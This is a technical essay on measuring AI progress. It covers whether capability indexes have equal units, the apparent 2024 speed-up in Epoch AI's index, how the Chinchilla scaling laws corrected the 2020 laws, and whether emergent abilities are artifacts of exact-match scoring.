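Many uses of a scale don't require equal steps. Psychologists have long argued about whether researchers may calculate averages from data that only give an order. Stevens thought they shouldn't, and the psychometrician Frederic Lord disagreed. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on scoring search engines, describes a compromise from a recent textbook. Researchers may do the calculation and report that an effect exists, but they shouldn't call it twice as big as another if the scale doesn't support that comparison.

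IQ scores help predict school results and job performance even though the size of their steps is set by convention. Lewis explains that regression, which fits a line through data, usually still works on a moderately stretched scale. The stretching matters when someone interprets the shape of the relationship. If income rose faster at high IQs, nobody could tell whether intelligence brings increasing rewards or the scale compresses differences at the top. Epoch's index can likewise predict a model's scores on benchmarks it has not taken, even if a ten-point gain does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

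If an index rises in a straight line through years of new models and benchmarks, it is tracking something regular, and forecasters have good reason to use it. But the straight line doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability, because stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others would turn the line into a curve that is just as stable.

Lewis thinks regularity can also come from the habits of developers and benchmark makers. He illustrates the danger by replacing each model's index score with its rank. Scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97, but ranks would be an absurd measure of the speed of progress. A company that released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one would appear to have made 100 times the progress.

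He accepts that people can compare some gaps without a unit. For example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, capability is closer to being proportional to Epoch's points than to their 250th power. Such comparisons rule out absurd scales, but they can't settle whether progress was 20% faster this year than last.

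Temperature is a more hopeful precedent. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how early thermometers differed on which temperature steps were equal. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that match at the freezing and boiling points of water differ by several degrees halfway between, because the two liquids expand differently. Nobody could check which was right without a thermometer already known to be correct.

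In the 1840s, the French chemist and physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by comparing thermometers of the same kind with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different types of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers gave nearly the same readings, so he preferred air. Thermodynamics later provided a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on any particular substance.

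AI researchers could copy Regnault by building two indexes in the same way from separate sets of benchmarks and checking whether the gaps are the same size on both. Ho and colleagues did something similar when they refitted their index after dropping random sets of benchmarks. They found much the same trend, although the refitted indexes still shared many benchmarks.

Lewis doubts that AI capability will soon be measured as successfully as temperature. Mercury and alcohol both expand almost linearly with temperature, whereas Epoch's points and METR's hours differ as much as a straight line and an exponential curve. AI also has few fixed points that anyone can reproduce, like the freezing and boiling points of water. A reader of his essay added that even the kelvin isn't an equal step for every purpose, because cooling something by one kelvin is much harder near absolute zero than at room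 temperature.

Hernández-Orallo tries to derive his unit, the bit, from theory. His test asks models to continue a sequence. He rates each puzzle by the length in bits of the most compact prompt that yields the answer, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to run it. The total is the logarithm of the time that a general search method, devised by computer scientist Leonid Levin, could take to find the answer. Twelve AI models ranked similarly on this scale and on Epoch's index, with a correlation of 0.76, but this is evidence only about their order. Language models may find patterns in ways quite unlike Levin's search, so it remains unclear whether one more bit is the same gain for them at every level.

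### Claims about growth that survive a change of scale

Some forecasts concern an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Ord asks which claims about such growth depend on the measure of capability. He writes A for the measure and f(A) for how fast it grows when it has reached that level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the proportional growth rate, eventually exceeds every fixed rate. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, which follows the curve

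$$A = e^{0.05t^2}$$

with *t* in months. The natural logarithm of A is 0.05*t*², which grows more slowly than an exponential. The same progress is therefore super-exponential on one measure and not on the other.

A finite-time singularity is a stronger claim, that the measure passes every finite level before some date. The time from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

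and there is a singularity if this total is finite. Each slice of the integral is the time that AI takes to get from one level to the next, which stays the same however researchers number the levels. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1, and A follows the curve 1/(1 − *t*). Its logarithm reaches infinity at the same moment. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the total is infinite, so there is no singularity. Nor is there one in the example of monthly growth.

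Ord's result holds only between measures he calls similar, meaning that if either grows without bound, so does the other. Hours and log hours are similar in this sense, so the dispute over which to use does not affect whether the trend has a singularity. A measure with a ceiling and one without are not similar.

His counterexample is reliability. Suppose a machine's error rate starts at 10% and falls by 2 percentage points a month.

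| Month | Correct answers | Average number of tasks per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column has a singularity in month 5, while the percentage of correct answers rises in a straight line and stops at 100. The singularity comes from the choice of measure, and physicists call this kind a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in other coordinates.

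A measure can also go to infinity because it covers only part of capability. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might leave AI weak in fields where nobody has a clear way to check the answers, so a singularity in computing efficiency would not guarantee one in general capability.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and treats a singularity as a sign that the equations must stop applying before that date. Whether the integral is finite depends on how growth behaves at levels that no model has reached, so Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the curve. A graph can show whether the growth rate has been rising, but replacing the capability measure with its logarithm can change the answer.

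## The apparent speed-up of 2024

A change in a trend line's slope is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that absolute rates of increase in its index are meaningless, but that "relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress". The biggest such change came in 2024, when the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast as before. There is a dispute over how much of that change came from the AI models and how much from the tests.

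### Two lines through 17 records

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch fitted the trend to the 17 models that set a new record on the index when they came out. It used two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. That is 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration in its headline.

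Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two lines, by ratios of about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. Two lines also scored better in 80 to 90% of 2,000 random resamples of the records. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024.

The slower line is based on little data. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and three of those were set within eight weeks around the start of 2022. GPT-4 then set a record of 125.8 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by just 0.8 points. Part of the speed-up is progress resuming after that slow year. Epoch also did not test the break against a smooth exponential curve, on which progress would have been speeding up all along.

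Ho and colleagues had already found nearly the same break in the original version of the index, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They also tested their method on simulated histories with steady progress, where it wrongly reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Resampling the real records doesn't rule out a false alarm, because a chance pattern in 17 records tends to reappear in samples drawn from them. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detected break as a reason to look for other evidence.

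In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for that evidence in four series. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and compared how well they predicted the following six months. The general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index had all sped up. The fourth series, an index built from the second version of WeirdML, had not sped up, and a single straight line fitted it best.

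In the three series that sped up, the data were fit best by one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch did not settle on a precise growth rate. The broad result held when Epoch filled in values between releases to keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

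Some people are persuaded that the speed-up is real because Epoch's index and METR's horizon agree. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, for example, uses the index as a "sanity check" on METR's faster trend. But this check is weaker the less independent the two scales are, and both may have the same fault.

### What steeper tests do to a steady trend

An essay that questions every existing scale of AI capability suggests that the tests caused at least part of the speed-up. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes in Epoch's index average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks.

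Suppose capability rises by exactly one unit a year. The first three models take an old test with a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 1. The last three take a new test with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. The model from year 2 takes both tests, which links them.

| Year | True capability | Old test | New test | Measured capability if both slopes are set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38% | | 0 |
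| 1 | 1 | 50% | | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 62% | 27% | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | | 73% | 3 |

The log odds of success rise by 0.5 a year on the old test and by 1 a year on the new one. An analyst who gives both tests a slope of 1 therefore measures half a unit of progress a year until year 2 and one unit a year afterwards. The measured pace doubles although the true pace stays constant. Any other shared slope gives the same ratio. With a slope of 0.75, for example, the two rates would be 0.67 and 1.33.

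### The join in METR's task set

METR's method resembles this example because it fits one slope to each AI model across all tasks. The suite combines single-step tasks that take people seconds with HCAST tasks that take a minute or more. A longer task is roughly a chain of single steps, so it may separate models more sharply. If one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 95%, they complete ten steps in a row 35% and 60% of the time, respectively. Their gap in log odds grows from 0.75 on one step to 1.02 on ten.

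The essay's main evidence is that the best models' average score on METR's suite starts rising faster at about 25%, roughly where the single-step tasks run out. METR also found a steeper trend in its original paper when it used only HCAST tasks. A mismatch in slopes would also help explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon shrank when METR replaced its failures on short tasks with successes.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, a version of GPT-3.5 has a horizon of 36 seconds and the first GPT-4 has one of about 5 minutes, so the best models' horizons had passed the one-minute join by March 2023. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024, while Epoch puts it in October 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 40%. The effect of the join could be gradual, because a model with a 5-minute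 horizon and a slope of 0.6 would still fail about 11% of ten-second tasks, but that doesn't adequately explain a delay of one to one and a half years.

### Why separate slopes may not be enough

Epoch's index gives each benchmark its own slope, which can remove the false speed-up in the example. If the models from years 1, 2 and 3 all take both tests, their log odds rise each year by 1 on the old test and by 2 on the new one. The fit gives the new test twice the slope and recovers a steady gain of one unit a year, so steeper slopes on newer benchmarks do not by themselves show that the index is wrong. The correction works as long as the fitted slopes are accurate and every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

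The fitted slopes of the older and newer benchmarks may be too close together. In the essay's fit without the penalty that keeps fitted values small, the newer benchmarks' slopes averaged about twice those of the older ones, instead of 1.5 times. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates gains on the newer benchmarks by a third, and a real speed-up of about 1.4 times would appear as 1.85. This correction is probably too large, because many models have results on both old and new benchmarks, and slopes fitted without a penalty are noisier.

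The assumption about shape is harder to check, and real benchmarks follow the logistic curve only roughly. Suppose that capability grows by one unit a year, and that each unit adds only 0.25 to the log odds on the old test at low scores, but 0.5 at the higher scores where its results overlap with the new test's. The overlap sets the old test's slope at 0.5, and the fit applies that slope to the low scores too. Each early year then counts as half a unit and each later year as a whole one, so the false speed-up returns even though each test has its own slope.

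A change in the benchmarks' subject matter can have a similar effect. If models gain two units a year in reasoning and one unit a year in other skills, an index that weights the two equally rises by 1.5 units a year. If new reasoning benchmarks come to dominate the index, it rises by nearly 2 units a year, even though the models are improving at the same rates as before.

The essay's author sees signs of both effects in Epoch's other series. MATH Level 5, the mathematics index's only benchmark from before 2024, has a slope 30 to 40% lower than those of the newer benchmarks. He thinks the bend in that index is smaller than in the general one, as he would expect from a smaller change in slopes, but admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. WeirdML, which shows no bend, is a single test with a shallow slope.

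WeirdML is informative mainly because it has no join between old and new benchmarks. Its shallow slope does not make it more informative, because a doubling in the pace of progress would double the yearly gain in log odds on any test. But Epoch AI has another explanation for WeirdML's straight line. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

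### The case that the models changed

The main reply to the essay is that AI models really did change in 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Epoch AI scores a November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129 and the reasoning model o1, released four weeks later, at 143. METR's time horizons for the two were about 9 and 39 minutes. A gradual change in the tests can't explain such a large gap between models released a month apart, although tests that favour reasoning could exaggerate it.

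But the estimated break comes too early. Epoch's 90% interval for its date ends on 19 August 2024, over three weeks before o1-preview came out. This may be partly because the fit required the two lines to meet. If scores jump but the fitted line can't, the line has to start climbing before the jump to reach the points after it. Epoch's later fit, which uses separate lines for reasoning and other models, avoids this problem.

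But models without reasoning also improved faster in 2024. On Epoch's scores, the best score among these models rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and the end of February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year. The average of 6 points a year that Epoch reports for them does not show this change. On METR's tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, more than doubled the previous best time horizon in June 2024.

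Reasoning models therefore can't be the whole cause. The same figures are also evidence against the idea that the index merely shifted towards reasoning models' strengths, though steeper tests could have inflated the gains of both kinds of model. Epoch says several things changed within a few months. Developers let models use more computing power while answering and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

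Epoch AI also warns that the three series that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The evidence so far best supports a real speed-up in those two fields, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### What could settle it

Neither Epoch AI nor METR appears to have answered the argument about slopes directly. Epoch switched to a Bayesian index in November 2026, but its description of the new method gives no estimate of the trend or of a break, so the switch doesn't answer the argument either. The new method estimates from the data how similar the slopes should be, which may reduce the error from a fixed penalty. But it still assumes a logistic curve for every benchmark, so the objection about shape would remain even if the new index also showed a break.

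The continued fast pace since 2024 does not settle whether AI progress itself sped up. The record rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to mid-2026, but steeper tests would keep the measured pace high for as long as they stayed in use. The cause matters to forecasters because three years at the faster of Epoch's two original rates adds about 21 points more than three years at the slower one. If steeper tests produced the difference, new, shallower benchmarks could slow the measured pace again.

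A direct test would rerun models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks, with similar slopes for the easy and hard ones. If the results still showed a speed-up, a switch to steeper tests could not be the cause. Ho and colleagues did not rule out that cause when they dropped benchmarks at random, because most random selections still move from shallow older benchmarks to steep newer ones.

The tasks would have to cover a wide range of capability. At the recent pace, models go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in less than a year. The same rise on WeirdML corresponds to going from roughly 128 to 163 on the index, a range that covers the best models from May 2024 to June 2026. Several benchmarks as wide as WeirdML, in different subjects and with more results from 2023, would show whether WeirdML's straight trend is typical.

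A measure that doesn't depend on benchmark scores could also help. For example, researchers could time programmers on the same kinds of jobs with models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 to see how much time each model saves. If the savings also began to grow faster in 2024, steeper benchmarks could not be the reason.

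## Scaling laws for training loss and their correction in 2022

Researchers can measure every model's training loss on the same text, so they don't have to join old tests to new ones. But the best-known scaling law for training loss was wrong, and for about two years developers who followed it trained models that were too large for the computing power they had. Researchers have since explained the error in unusual detail.

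### Bigger models or more text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. Loss fell along a power law as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute. When neither text nor compute was the limit, doubling a model's parameters cut its loss by about 5%.

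A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C to the power 0.73 and the best amount of text as C to the power 0.27. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind re-estimated these exponents using over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that both were close to 0.5.

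| With 100 times the compute | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens | 3.5 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens per parameter | about an eighth as many | unchanged |

In the meantime, developers had mostly used their compute to make models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on about half a token per parameter.

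### One formula, three estimates and a test

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because nobody can fully predict what people write. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by the limited amount of training text. The power laws of 2020 had no E term, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero.

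At the best size for a budget, 1% more parameters must lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens would, since otherwise the developer should shift compute from one to the other. That condition is αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and combining it with C = 6ND gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly 0.5.

The team estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave 0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. The losses at each budget form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size, so they fitted a parabola to each valley and a line through the lowest points, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted all five constants of the formula to the results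 at once and got 0.46.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its estimates using the same amount of training compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The estimates put the best size for that amount of compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters, while the 2020 formula gives roughly 800 billion. The test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, a level Chinchilla passed more than a year earlier.

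This was a demanding held-out test, at about 190 times the largest compute budget used for the valleys. It confirmed that Gopher was too big, but two large runs can't determine an exponent precisely. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and its training on four times as much text made it more likely that some of the test answers were in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of curvature at high compute, which would make even their recommended sizes too large.

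### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between the 2020 and 2022 results to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. The 2020 experiments used one schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down, and their losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule matched to their length. Two papers from 2024 found that this explains little of the gap.

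*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examines how each team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers the model can use, because the trends looked cleaner without them. An approximation by Pearce and Song shows that embeddings can be most of the parameters in a small model, though they add little to the count in a large one.

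| Parameters without embeddings | All parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million |
| 10 million | 20 million |
| 100 million | 122 million |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion |

If parameters and tokens both rise 3.5-fold from the first row to the second, compute rises 12-fold and the exponent is 0.5. Without embeddings, parameters appear to rise 10-fold and compute 35-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.65. Leaving out the compute used by the embeddings also changes which model looks best for a given amount of compute, and that raises the exponent further. Pearce and Song simulated runs from Chinchilla's formula, over the model sizes used in 2020 and without embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

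Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected it one step at a time in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024).

| Set-up, each row adding a change | Exponent | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 experiments | 0.84 | |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.71 | the compute axis |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | the training |
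| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 | the training |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 | the training |

The sequence starts above 0.73 because that figure already included a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. Without that correction, the 2020 exponent was 0.88.

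The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the smallest models' entire training should have been. Those models needed extra text to get past it, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. The batches, of about half a million tokens, were also too big for small models, whose weights were adjusted only a few hundred times.

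Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row is 0.50 even though the learning rate was never lowered.

Counting the final layer changes the measure on the horizontal axis, so every old run moves to a new position with the same loss, without retraining. A shorter warm-up or a better-tuned optimiser keeps the same measure but produces different models, with different losses. When the corrections are applied in this order, counting the final layer accounts for about two-fifths of the fall from 0.84 to 0.50, though its share might differ in another order. Pearce and Song attribute a larger share to counting, partly because they start from 0.73 and did not identify the warm-up problem.

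The mistakes badly misled developers choosing a model size but had much less effect on forecasts of the loss itself. Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each level of compute and found that the curves from their first and last set-ups nearly coincide. The two errors happened to cancel, because poor training had made the small models' losses too high while undercounting had made their compute figures too low.

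This luck doesn't extend to much larger compute budgets, where it matters that the 2020 law has no floor on loss. Under that law, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so halving it takes about a million times the compute. But if the irreducible loss is 1.8, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 2, because 1 is below the floor.

### An error in the correction

Chinchilla's third estimate, the fit of the whole formula, was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again.

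| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had fewer than 500. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that the interval was too narrow because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

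B is five times as large in the refit, but its estimate is imprecise (the standard error is about 1,300) and a larger β offsets the increase. At 10 billion tokens, which is within the range of the data, E and the data term add up to 2.28 with either set of constants. At 10 trillion, which is a forecast beyond that range, they add up to 1.77 with the original constants and 1.85 with the refit.

This correction changed the forecasting model but none of the measured losses. It was clearly justified, since the mistake is documented and the new exponent agrees with the other two estimates. It also supports the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which Chinchilla was trained. But for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

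### What a unit of loss is worth

Researchers measure loss in nats. A loss of L means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of *e* to the power −L, taking the geometric mean over the text. With the refitted constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which correspond to probabilities of 13.5% and 13.9%.

That is a 1.3% difference in loss between two models that were nearly 8 percentage points apart on MMLU. Loss is averaged over every token, including many that any decent model can guess, so a small change in the average can hide a large change on the few tokens that depend on knowing some chemistry. Porian and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. Predicting task scores from loss requires fitting a further curve.

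The loss per token also depends on how a developer splits the text into tokens. If the tokens are twice as long, the loss per token roughly doubles, even if the model predicts the text equally well. Kaplan and colleagues therefore warned that some of their constants have no fundamental meaning. Measuring loss per byte avoids this problem, and Hoffmann and colleagues used that measure to compare Chinchilla with Gopher on other collections of text.

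Loss also does not show whether progress is slowing. By the refitted formula, 100 times Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss by 0.088 nats, and another 100 times would lower it by only 0.039. But the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor of 2.3 each time, so the two steps are equal on a logarithmic axis. Using that axis requires knowing where the floor is, and the two fits disagree. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.23 nats above the floor in the original fit and 0.16 in the refit.

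### Whether the laws still hold

The exponent near 0.5 has held up in further checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%. All three give about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately introduced errors into the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it nearly constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count made the best ratio change with compute, because a fixed amount is a large share of a small model's count and a negligible share of a large one's. Leaving out the embeddings had caused a similar distortion.

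Fitting parabolas has a smaller flaw. The loss curves are slightly lopsided when α and β differ, so the bottom of the parabola misses the true minimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with noise-free simulated data. The paper also reanalysed Meta's published runs for Llama 3, where most of the error came from the choice of model sizes to test. The parabola method overestimated the best amount of training text for the largest model by about 60%, wasting 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. The waste was small because the loss curve is fairly flat near its minimum.

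Czech and colleagues report that developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal point, but deliberately train smaller products on more text than the compute-optimal amount. The compute-optimal point minimises loss for a given training budget and doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for smaller models.

The formula may still change. *Skaling* (2026) uses Chinchilla's exponents but links the parameter and data terms much as the 2020 law did. Its errors for the most distant predictions were barely smaller than those of Chinchilla's formula on one full set of runs, but about a sixth as large on a restricted set. Chinchilla's formula had explained 99.5% of the variance in the full set, so a close fit is weak evidence of how well a law extrapolates.

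Text is another constraint, and the correction made it tighter. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion, 216 trillion. None of their runs repeated text, so their formula treats every token as new. Other researchers have added terms for repeated text, but forecasts that use the original formula assume that new text won't run out.

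The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between o1 and o3. They forecast the share of problems a model solves, R, instead of its loss:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

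Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that yields half the gain, and B sets the steepness. A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula. The fraction is the logistic curve that METR fits to its results, with log compute in place of log task length.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to a run's results up to 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and used it to predict the results up to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. But the ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, so a curve fitted to one recipe can't predict what another will achieve. The ceiling also depends on the problems, because the same model would have a lower pass rate on a harder set.

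*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which would eventually pass 100%. Both explained over 99% of the variation on average, since most runs end long before the pass rate levels off. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. By comparison, Chinchilla's test used about 190 times the compute of the largest of its nine budgets.

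## Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Training loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but on some tasks, models of many sizes do no better than guessing, and then a larger model does far better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argues that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. Critics replied a year later that many of these jumps came from marking answers as either right or wrong, and that they disappear when the same answers earn partial credit.

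### Addition and truthfulness

One example is arithmetic by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports GPT-3's accuracy at adding two three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

Another example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with up to 7.1 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 points above chance.

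Both jumps span a wide gap in size. The largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much training compute as the next largest GPT-3 model, and the largest Gopher model used about 43 times as much as the next largest Gopher model. With no models in between, nobody can tell where in the gap the scores began to climb, or how steeply.

### Ten tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives the best-known alternative explanation. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match is *p* to the tenth power, the same calculation as for ten steps in a row in METR's tasks. Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from 11% to 60%, although the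 average number of correct tokens rises only from 8 to 9.5.

A scaling law can supply *p*. A loss of ℓ on each token means that *p* is *e* to the power −ℓ, so for an answer of *k* tokens

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^{k} = e^{-k\ell}$$

In the table below, the loss on a ten-token task halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger (a rate chosen for illustration).

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
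|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The smallest model would need about 3,000 questions, on average, to get one exactly right. A tester with 100 questions would almost certainly record a score of zero and might conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

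Multiple-choice marking can have a similar effect. If a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer on a two-option question from 45% to 49%, it still gets no credit, because the wrong answer remains more likely. If the probability rises to 51%, the model gets full credit.

Schaeffer and his co-authors admit that the tokens in an answer aren't independent. They use the formula to show that steady improvement can produce curves like the published ones.

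### Making jumps disappear and appear

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. Four sizes of GPT-3 had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scored by exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared abruptly as the models grew. Improvement was gradual when the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

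At most five of the 39 preferred scores in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, showed signs of emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because those are natural ways to mark many kinds of task. Changing the score for a single family of models gives better evidence. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on several multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

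They also point out that some jumps would appear by chance among so many combinations of task, score and model family. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

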